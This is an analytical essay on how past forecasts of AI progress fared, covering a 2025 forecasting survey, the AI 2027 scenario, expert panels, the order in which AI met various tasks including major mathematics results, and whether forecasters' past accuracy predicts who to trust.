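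The respondents' forecasts a year ahead were good, though these were people who expected faster AI progress than most. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting on their own, and both ratings went up. Respondents gave only a 30% chance of a higher rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but that one went up too. A model could reach that threshold by inventing new threats or by giving non-experts meaningful help in creating such weapons. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to do the first. They didn't expect models to do the second either, and they were wrong about that.

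The revenue forecast was the furthest off. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion partly explains the error, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better starting figure would have been about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, while actual growth was about 4.8 times.

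### Grading AI 2027 while it is still running

*AI 2027* has dates and numbers for each stage of its story, which makes it possible to grade the scenario before the story ends. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a simple method:

1. Write a detailed path of how the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are following roughly that path. If they are, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the story.
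4. Stretch or compress the rest of the path to match.

In February 2026 the project estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, had full automation of coding lead to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, so the period would run from December 2027 to about May 2029. The project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and after allowing for this it estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

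The 65% depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averages across categories such as revenue and computing power ranged from 58% to 66%. Weighting the 15 predictions equally gave higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which had mostly kept to schedule. The project preferred the lower figure because, in its team's view, computing power is easier to predict than what a given amount of it will achieve.

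By July the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75%, which implied that AI would automate coding by the middle of 2027. Part of the rise may have come from the project dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included one of the scenario's worst misses, on SWE-bench Verified.

Figures published since then allow a rougher check on individual items:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
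|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's yearly revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI, end of 2026 | 1.9 times | about 1.7 times in November |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | about three working weeks | on course for about 6 hours |

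The revenue figures for 2026 come from Todd, who also made the 6-hour forecast and thought in October that it was on track. Lifland and colleagues estimated the 1.7 in November from METR's data, and it may not measure quite the same thing as the scenario's 1.9. The figure of three working weeks comes from the forecasting model behind the scenario, and METR has since changed its tasks.

The time horizon is the most striking miss. In February the project found it growing at 104% of that model's pace. But the model's curve steepens over time, so a single early pace figure could not have shown how much faster growth would need to become. In April 2026 the best measured horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, so reaching three working weeks by December would have taken more than six doublings in about eight months.

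Naam grades the scenario more harshly, finding its time horizons 111 times too long against OpenAI's figures for in-house work and 114 times too long against Google's. This is a fair objection to treating those horizons as a measure of real research work. It is less clearly evidence that the scenario got the speed wrong, because the gap would exist even if progress on METR's kind of task had been exactly on schedule.

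A weakness of the method is that it assumes the forecast path is right and measures only how fast events move along it. Revenue is well ahead of schedule and time horizons are well behind, so a planner who stretched every date by the same factor would be wrong about both.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel began taking forecasts in the summer of 2025, and many of its early questions ask about the end of 2026. Todd, a panellist, reviewed some of them in October 2026:

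| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most panellists) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming contests) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

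Todd had also forecast that AI would reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and AI came within three points of that more than three years early. Corrections to the test may explain some of the jump. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If the answer key was wrong for many of them, a system could have solved those problems before June without getting credit.

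A review held before the deadline is also biased toward finding forecasts that were too slow, even if just as many were too fast. If AI passes a forecast for December 2026 in July, we can tell by October that it was too slow, but a forecast that is too fast can't fail until December. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may yet turn out too high. The survey for 2025 does not have this bias, because everything in it came due on the same day.

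But the gaps on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large for this to explain. Panellists correctly predicted that AI would not yet have much effect on GDP or employment.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

Todd says he made errors partly because progress sped up around 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The same uncertainty seems to have affected other forecasters.

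In January 2026, when the best time horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. This was also a hedge between two growth rates. METR's long-run pace implied about 17 hours and the faster pace since 2023 implied about 32, so her forecast was almost exactly in the middle.

This is a sensible way to forecast, because fast trends often slow down and a forecaster who thinks the two trends equally likely should put the median somewhere between them. But the forecast will probably be wrong whichever trend continues. This time the fast trend continued, so everyone who had hedged underestimated the speed of progress. A researcher quoted in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) had gone further and expected progress in 2026 to be slower than in 2025. The researcher later expected it to be a good deal faster, partly because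 more useful AI speeds up AI research.

Todd's second reason is about percentages. Scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve, slow at the bottom, steep in the middle and slow again at the top. Suppose a system has a 2% score and the odds of its solving a problem double at each step. Someone who sees the first step, from 2% to 4%, and assumes a gain of two points each time will be far too low:

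| Step | Score if the odds keep doubling | Score if each step adds the same number of points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% |
| 7 | 72% | 16% |
| 9 | 91% | 20% |

The mistake matters most on new, difficult benchmarks, where all scores are near zero, and these are the benchmarks forecasters like to ask about.

The S-curve can't be the whole explanation, though. On FrontierMath, the odds of solving a problem about doubled in 2025, as the score rose from 24% to 40%. Over the next nine months, the score rose from 40% to 94%, and the odds increased about 23-fold. A forecaster who accounted for the S-curve and extended the 2025 rate would have expected a score of only a little over 50% by September 2026. The rest of the increase came from a real acceleration, the repairs to the test, or both.

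The survey for 2025 suggests a third reason. Some respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but the companies published them. Others cited no trend and said only that the benchmark looked hard.

Superforecasters usually predicted the slowest progress. They may have been assuming that things would stay roughly as they were, which is the safest guess on most questions about world affairs and did well on average in the 2022 tournament. In LEAP, too, experts tend to predict more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagree, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

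### Forecasts that were too fast

Two forecasts of scores on SWE-bench Verified were too high. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey predicted 88% for the end of 2025, and *AI 2027* predicted 85% for mid-2025. Some survey respondents reasoned that scores climb quickly on the steep part of the S-curve, but at 72% the steepest part was already over. The odds of solving a problem rose 1.7-fold on this benchmark in 2025, compared with about eightfold on Cybench and OSWorld, so progress was slow even after allowing for the curve. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it tested, and estimates that between 5% and 10% of the problems are faulty. Epoch AI remains slightly puzzled that no single model scored higher.

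Forecasters also overestimated how worried the public would be. The survey asked what share of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 2%, and the actual share was about 0.6%. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project said its forecast of public concern was *AI 2027*'s biggest error so far, though it suspected it had picked a poor measure.

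Then there are the people who run AI companies. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had logged 11 well-known predictions by September 2026, of which five had come due. One was right, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were wrong:

- Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
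- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The site picks the loudest predictions, and people repeat bold claims more than careful ones, so one out of five is probably worse than these people's usual record. Todd thinks company leaders' forecasts were only a little too fast. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. The radiology forecast was much further off, by more than five years so far.

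The State of AI Report, an annual review run by an investor, grades its own predictions each year. Of 57 graded predictions, 30 were right, 8 partly right and 19 wrong. The misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model. This was graded a miss a year later but came true soon afterwards, so a strict one-year deadline can count early predictions as wrong.

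### Ranges that were too narrow

Forecasters can also fail by being overconfident. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, asked readers roughly 30 questions about where AI would be in 2027 and 2030. Readers were to give a probability for half of the questions and, for the rest, a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

For one question, forecasters gave ranges for the share of human contestants that the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. A few months later, before anyone knew the answer, Carlini (2025) found that at most half of the ranges could be right.

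A group's forecasts can be shown to be overconfident before the event. Suppose three people give 90% confidence ranges of 10–30%, 40–60% and 70–90%. The ranges don't overlap, so at least two of the three people will be wrong, whereas about nine in ten such ranges should be right. Carlini found the same pattern on every question, although anyone could have avoided being wrong by answering 0–100%. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. In November 2026, traders on Polymarket thought Anthropic would probably go public at a valuation more than three times the top of that range.

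Narrow ranges are especially risky when the quantity grows exponentially. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a time horizon doubles every three to seven months. It will grow by a factor of between 3.3 and 16 in one year and between 11 and 256 in two, so an honest two-year forecast has to give a range that looks almost too wide to be useful.

### How many separate tests these are

Five or six grading exercises all found forecasts that were too slow. The exercises overlap heavily, so together they are weaker evidence than independent tests would be. Steinhardt and the 2022 tournament both used MATH. AI Digest's survey and LEAP both used FrontierMath, and the survey and *AI 2027* both used SWE-bench Verified. Three graded revenue, which in each case came mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic.

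The people involved in these exercises also overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both the 2022 tournament and LEAP, Cotra came third in AI Digest's survey, and the AI Futures Project helped analyse that survey and graded its own scenario. If the errors of five exercises have a correlation of 0.6, which seems plausible here, together they provide about as much evidence as one and a half independent exercises.

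It is probably better to count surprises than forecasting exercises, because one surprise can make many forecasts wrong. The first surprise came in 2021–2023, when language models improved much faster than expected. The second began around the end of 2024, when companies started training models heavily by trial and error, and most forecasts made in 2025 underestimated progress because of it. Two surprises in the same direction are some evidence that people tend to expect too little of AI, but they are far from proof of a lasting bias.

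Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Steinhardt's machine-learning researchers improved in a year, and Todd says his forecasts were more accurate after the end of 2025. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how much AI would change society by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, then answered the same question nine months later. The superforecasters started lower and moved further, by 0.39 points against the experts' 0.20, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

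Someone who shortens every new forecast because the old ones were too slow may overshoot. In March 2026, for example, Cotra replaced the 24-hour forecast with a guess of over 100 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours, though on harder tasks.

The next big group of questions from the 2022 tournament will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

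## How past forecasts did on order

A forecaster who expects every capability too late can still get the order right. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues is the best place to check whether AI researchers did so. Its 32 tasks range from video games to research mathematics, and respondents expected AI to be able to do 20 of them within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

### The score in 2023

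By February 2023, in Levermore's judgement, AI had met ten of the 32 tasks. His Brier score of 0.21 comes from rounding each forecast to a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arrival by then:

| Forecast chance | Tasks | Met by February 2023 | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |

The penalties add up to 6.80, or 0.21 when divided by 32. AI had achieved half of the eight tasks the experts thought most likely and a quarter of the rest, so the experts seem to have had some idea which tasks would come first.

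To measure how much the experts knew, Levermore randomly reassigned their forecasts among the tasks once, which gave a score of 0.31. This shuffle keeps the experts' overall optimism and destroys only the match between forecasts and tasks, so a worse score afterwards suggests that the experts had the order partly right.

The average over all possible shuffles is easy to work out. AI had met 10 of the 32 tasks, so a 10% forecast dealt to a random task has an expected penalty of

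(10/32) × 0.9² + (22/32) × 0.1² = 0.26

A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, and the single 90% forecast scores 0.56 on average across shuffles. The average over all 32 forecasts is 0.27. Levermore's one shuffle happened to score worse than that, which made the experts look better by comparison. About 11% of all shuffles would score at least as well as the experts did, so the test is only weak evidence that the experts knew the order.

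The score also depends on the verdicts on individual tasks. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same list in 2023 and counted the high-school history essay as met, while Levermore did not. Changing that one verdict worsens the score from 0.21 to 0.24, which is barely better than always saying 50%.

Counting pairs gives a similar result. Pairing each of the ten tasks that AI had met with each of the 22 that it had not gives 220 pairs. Going by the typical answers in Levermore's table, the experts put 105 pairs in the right order and 57 in the wrong order. The other 58 were ties, mostly because so many of the typical answers were "10 years". The experts were right on 65% of the untied pairs, better than the 50% expected from guessing. But this count leaves out the 231 pairs in which AI had met neither task, one of which was laundry and the Putnam.

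### The same survey in December 2026

The table below lists ten of the tasks with the pooled medians from Grace and colleagues, which have fewer ties than Levermore's figures. The dates for Python and the essay are Alexander's.

| Task | Median forecast, in years from 2016 | When AI met it |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players on new levels | 3 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | not yet |
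| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 6 | not by 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in good Python | 8.2 | 2021 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | not by 2023 |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 9.6 | 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 11.8 | not by 2023 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 33 | not by 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 33.8 | 2025 |
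| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 | 2026 |

Suppose first that the five tasks with verdicts from 2023 are still unmet. Then AI has met four tasks and not the other six, and the pairs work out as follows:

- The four met tasks arrived in the forecast order, so all 6 pairs among them are right.
- Python came before six unmet tasks. The forecast had it ahead of three of them (LEGO, the race and the bestseller).
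- The essay came before the same six. The forecast had it ahead of two (the race and the bestseller).
- The Putnam and the theorems each came before the same six. The forecast had them behind all six.

That makes 11 concordant pairs out of 30, or 37%. In February 2023, when Python was the only one of the ten that Levermore counted as met, the same forecasts scored 6 out of 9, or 67%. The two mathematics tasks account for 12 of the 19 wrong pairs. While these tasks were unmet, they could only raise the score, because the experts had expected them to come near the end.

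The assumption about the other five tasks could be wrong. If a robot had won the race in the spring of 2026, the share would stay at 37% (13 of 35). If a program had beaten the best Angry Birds players in 2024, it would rise to 51%. The theorem task may also count as unmet, because it requires AI to think up the theorems as well as prove them, and people chose the problems in the best-known results of 2026. In that case the share would be 46% (11 of 24). In each of these cases, the experts did no better than guessing on the ten tasks.

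The ten aren't a random sample, though. They include the most lopsided cases on the list and only one of the tasks that AI had accomplished by February 2023. The share for all 32 would probably be higher.

AI Impacts asked researchers about the same tasks again in the summer of 2022. Alexander found that the order they expected had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with what had arrived by 2023, where 1 would be a perfect match. They expected AI to win at the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had already reached that standard in 2019, and they again put Angry Birds first. But they forecast the Putnam for 2027 instead of 2051 and top theorems for 2037 instead of 2066. Among the tasks in the table, excluding Python, which AI had already mastered, the 2022 respondents have so far ordered 9 of 18 untied pairs correctly, compared with 5 of 21 for the 2016 respondents.

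Alexander suspects that respondents don't work out dates. In 2016 they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium-sounding ones five to ten, and hard-sounding ones about 50. In 2022 they gave much the same intervals, counting from that year. If Alexander is right, the order in such a survey mostly reflects how hard the tasks sound.

### Mathematics

Nothing on the 2023 list sounded harder than solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Forecasters placed it late almost without exception:

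| Forecaster | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, late 2023 | even chance by 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | even chance by about 2054 |
| LEAP's median expert, 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 |

The December 2024 figure comes from Todd's account of the survey. The LEAP question in Murphy and colleagues' report was easier, since it also counted AI that substantially assisted with a solution. The forecast date was about four years later in the second survey of researchers than in the first, although AI had improved at mathematics in between. In both surveys the date was 27 to 30 years away, as we would expect if Alexander's explanation is right.

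AI improved faster than forecasters expected on FrontierMath, a benchmark of math problems with known answers. By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 that people made before seeing its score, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel later expected scores of 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but AI passed both levels in 2026.

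Todd had expected a larger gap between answering questions like these and having new ideas. That was reasonable, and most mathematicians would probably have agreed. Open problems did stay difficult for AI for a while. By mid-2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had settled 9 of 353 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences (9%), according to *LeanMarathon* (2026).

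On September 1, 2026, after rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). A week later the company published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop making sense, in a finite time. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether this could happen. A computer checked the proof in the proof language Lean.

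Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already done some of the groundwork. They had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI acknowledged that their work on the related Euler equations came first.

The next release was much broader. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and, on October 6, published papers reporting results on 372 of them. OpenAI classed 63% of these results as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases, and 42% came with Lean proofs. It had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, so it was practical to repeat the method on thousands of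 problems.

One of these papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line. Mathematicians had never been able to rule out a whole strip of the region where stray zeros might be, and the paper ruled out a quarter of that region. Frank Calegari remarked that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the hypothesis itself. That expectation was wrong, though only by weeks. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis on November 20.

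The survey's order within mathematics held up fairly well. The Putnam came first, as forecast. The milestones for publishable theorems and a Millennium problem came within weeks of each other, and which was first depends on when one thinks AI began to prove theorems "routinely". The large errors were in how the survey ordered mathematical milestones relative to all the others.

Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something close to this in July 2025, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

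### What mathematics overtook

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, respondents expected robots to fold laundry and wire houses before AI could prove publishable theorems or solve a Millennium problem. They got the order wrong for all four pairs of a physical and a mathematical task. Robots still don't meet the survey's standard for folding laundry, and wiring a house is harder to automate.

The same respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task before it solved a famous open problem. AI solved the problem in 2026, but it still couldn't meet Epoch AI's standard for an ordinary employee.

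Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes an informal version of the same belief. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his sceptical colleagues would have said that AI could not take over the world without warning. They would have expected people to see it break out of containment and solve Millennium problems first, and that would be the time to panic. This forecast places great mathematics among the last capabilities to arrive before an AI could take over. Aaronson thinks the warnings have now arrived and that people are changing their criteria to avoid admitting it. Another reading is that the sceptics chose a bad warning sign, much as Hofstadter did with chess, since a system can prove great theorems and remain poor at much else. The mathematics alone can't settle this, because both readings predict it.

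The record on research is mixed. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a good machine-learning paper before it proved publishable theorems. AI has now achieved far more in mathematics than in choosing what to study, as its failure to design useful tests for METR suggests. The October papers also suggest this. Leech and colleagues call the Riemann result unprecedented in importance but rate its originality low, because the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

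### Ranking jobs, and a roboticist's list

The belief that physical work would be automated first is older than the survey. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford ranked 702 American occupations by their risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical classifier on those labels, using nine job requirements they thought were hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to all 702. Occupations with a risk above 70% made up 47% of American employment, a figure that became famous.

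The ranking of occupations in "The Future of Employment" has had less attention than its estimate of the total share of jobs at risk. The paper gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance of automation and roofers 90%, but mathematicians about 5% and developers of application software about 4%. Those pairs look reversed compared with what AI can do in December 2026. The classifier treated originality as a barrier to automation, and it was trained on the intuitions of machine-learning researchers, the same kind of people who answered the 2016 survey.

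Frey and Osborne ranked whole jobs, though, and no one has automated the job of a mathematician, which also includes teaching, choosing problems and explaining results. Their forecast also covered a decade or two, a period that hasn't quite ended. In a reappraisal ten years later, they concluded that generative AI had weakened the barriers to automating creative and social work done remotely, while work that depends on meeting people in person remained protected. This change brings their ranking closer to what has happened.

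Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, got closer. On January 1, 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has graded every year since. Most of the dates are the earliest at which he thought something could happen:

| Milestone | Not before |
|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration of a conversational agent that keeps track of context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns | 2023 |
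| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home | 2026 |
| Robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2028 |
| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | 2030 |

ChatGPT appeared a month before 2023 began. AI can now hold a conversation, but robots still lack general-purpose hands, so Brooks had the order right. The 2016 survey, by contrast, forecast that robots would fold laundry by 2022. Brooks had spent decades building robots and knew how badly they handle objects.

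But an earliest date is a weaker claim than a median, because only an early arrival can refute it. "Not before 2023" for conversation and "not before 2030" for hands are both true if hands arrive in 2031 and conversation in 2050. A cautious forecaster can therefore avoid errors without predicting much about order. The list also has no milestone in mathematics, which would have been the hardest test.

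### *AI 2027*, item by item

Company revenue has run ahead of *AI 2027* and coding benchmarks have run behind it, but the most important difference in timing concerns hacking. In the scenario, a model called Agent-2 can find and exploit software flaws at scale in early 2027. About a year earlier than that, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws on its own.

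This changes the order as well as the date. In the scenario's model, the 80% time horizon reached 120 hours, or three working weeks, shortly before Agent-2, but the Mythos preview's was about three hours. So an AI system became very good at finding flaws long before it could work alone for weeks. A government that had waited for AI to complete long, independent projects before preparing for AI hacking would have prepared too late.

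### Ten tasks for 2026

Ajeya Cotra tried a much shorter forecast. In January 2026 she chose five areas and named two tasks in each, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), graded them on August 13:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: met | Match a strong human player at Slay the Spire 2: not met |
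| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not met |
| Designing games | Make a passable visual novel: probably met | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel: not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: met | Write a paper fit for a top journal: met in spirit |

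The percentages imply that each of the five easier tasks should come before each of the five harder ones, which gives 25 pairs. If the ambiguous journal paper counts as met in August, 17 of these pairs can be scored. Fifteen are correct, because the three easier tasks that AI had met came before all five harder ones. The other two are wrong because the journal paper, a harder task, came before the birthday party and the short film, which are easier ones.

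Cotra's score of 15 out of 17 is far better than the 2016 survey's, but her test was easier. She was forecasting less than a year ahead, and within each area she had picked one task to be harder than the other. Without those same-area pairs, her score is 12 out of 14. Both misses involve mathematics, as most of the survey's did. Cotra judged that, overall, AI was meeting the tasks 30–50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics well ahead of her forecasts and logistics and video roughly on schedule.

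### Do checkable tasks come first?

Mathematics, programming and finding software flaws fit the rule that AI masters a skill sooner when a computer can check the result and the AI can practise quickly. The ten tasks from 2016 provide a rough test of it.

The rule holds for seven of them. Python, the Putnam and the theorems are checkable and quick to practise, and AI has met all three. Laundry, LEGO and the race need a physical robot, which can only practise slowly, and no program can check whether a novel will be a bestseller.

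StarCraft and Angry Birds are exceptions to the rule. A computer keeps score in both and a program can play them endlessly, yet AI had not reached the forecast milestone for either by 2023, probably because companies saw little to gain from further work on them. Essay writing is an exception in the other direction. Only a reader can judge whether an essay deserves high marks, but AI could write one that did by 2023 because language models had learned from the enormous amount of prose people had already written.

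A cruder rule, that AI achieves the tasks whose output is text and misses the rest, does better. It gets nine of the ten right and fails only on the bestseller. Levermore saw the start of this pattern in 2023, when AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing text and code and slower in games and robotics. In 2016, though, neither rule would have looked better than the researchers' view that folding a shirt is easier than a mathematics competition.

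How easily work can be checked also changes over time. In May 2026 Meta published computer-readable versions of 26 mathematics textbooks that were full of errors, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes. In early September a swarm of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and experts agreed that it had worked. By November the same job took 30 hours. Within about six months, research proofs went from very hard to check by machine to fairly easy. A forecaster using the rule in 2023 would have had to predict that change too.

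The rule may not explain the discoveries either. More than half of OpenAI's October results came without a complete Lean proof, and its agents finished searching for the Navier–Stokes proof before the 17-hour check began. Checking could still matter a lot in training, where a model learns from many problems whose answers a computer can grade, but companies publish little about that.

Another reason to be careful with any such pattern is that nearly every list forecasters score is made up of tasks that are easy to specify. Cotra notes that she chose her tasks partly for this reason, and that it makes them easier for AI than most of what people do. A task needs a clear pass mark to get onto a list, and AI companies can train models to meet that mark. Work that nobody can define precisely, such as deciding which problem deserves a year of effort, seldom appears on these lists, so its place in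 the order is rarely scored.

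## Whether a good record shows which path to trust

Past accuracy seems a fair way to choose between rival accounts of AI's path. The argument runs:

1. These forecasters were right about the last two years.
2. Forecasting skill carries over from one question to another.
3. So their account of the path is probably right.

Both premises are partly true, but they support the conclusion much less than they seem to.

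### Who was right, and about what

The best evidence for the first premise is the forecasting record of AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. According to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, staff members Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in AI Digest's survey for 2025. They did especially well on the hacking benchmark Cybench and on public concern about AI.

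By luck alone, three named people would all finish in the top tenth about once in a thousand tries. But the project named only staff who agreed to share their results. If ten had taken part, luck would put at least three of them in the top tenth about 7% of the time, so the result is still some evidence of skill.

None of the survey's questions measured how much AI was speeding up AI research, the claim that most separates *AI 2027* from rival forecasts. Second Thoughts made a similar point early in 2026. Events overall were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but by the project's own estimate the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had forecast for that date. By November, the estimated speed-up was close to the scenario's figure for the end of the year. Someone judging the scenario by its central claim would have rated it lower in February and higher in November,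 relying on uncertain measurements both times.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the group's median date for fully automated coding by three to five years, mainly because the group had rebuilt its model of automated research, and less because of new evidence about AI. The group's good survey forecasts came before that rebuild, so they only weakly support the new model.

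### Whether skill carries over

Forecasting skill lasts from one year to the next on similar questions. In the Good Judgment Project, a series of tournaments on world events, about 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year, according to an AI Impacts review reproduced on Longterm Wiki. But most of those forecasts were for only one to six months ahead, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. In Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, accuracy fell towards chance on questions three to five years ahead, though by less than some who cite the study suggest.

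Skill may not carry over between subjects either. The literature review in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system that makes forecasts, concludes that superforecasters in one domain do not necessarily excel in another. The survey for 2025 shows something similar within a single group. Respondents could add a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Epoch AI found that 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained it, but only 58% of those for AI companies' revenue did.

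The Forecasting Research Institute tested the second premise more directly by comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from its 2022 tournament with their forecasts of various catastrophic risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters did not lean towards higher or lower estimates of these risks.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that there is no link, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly. If a fraction R of the variation in people's scores reflects real skill, then

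observed correlation = true correlation × √R

If R is 0.25, the observed correlation would be half the true one. A study of 169 people should detect a true correlation of 0.4, which would show up as 0.2, but would probably miss one of 0.2, which would show up as 0.1. The test is therefore good evidence against a strong link but weak evidence against a modest one. The test also concerns risk, and two people can agree on a path while disagreeing about how dangerous it is.

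*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) describes a related test in a survey about computers that might have experiences. The researchers measured how well participants predicted their own group's answers, then checked whether this accuracy correlated with about 50 other responses. Only four of the correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The more accurate participants tended to expect faster growth to very large numbers of digital minds. But predicting a group's answers is a different skill from predicting events, so this pattern shows little about who is right.

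AI Digest's survey allows a more direct test of whether a good record shows which path to trust. Epoch AI split the respondents by when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. On the benchmarks related to AI research, those who expected this by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. The gap is tiny, since individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

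The people with early dates did forecast faster progress on benchmarks. That would have made their forecasts more accurate on Cybench and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where most people overestimated progress.

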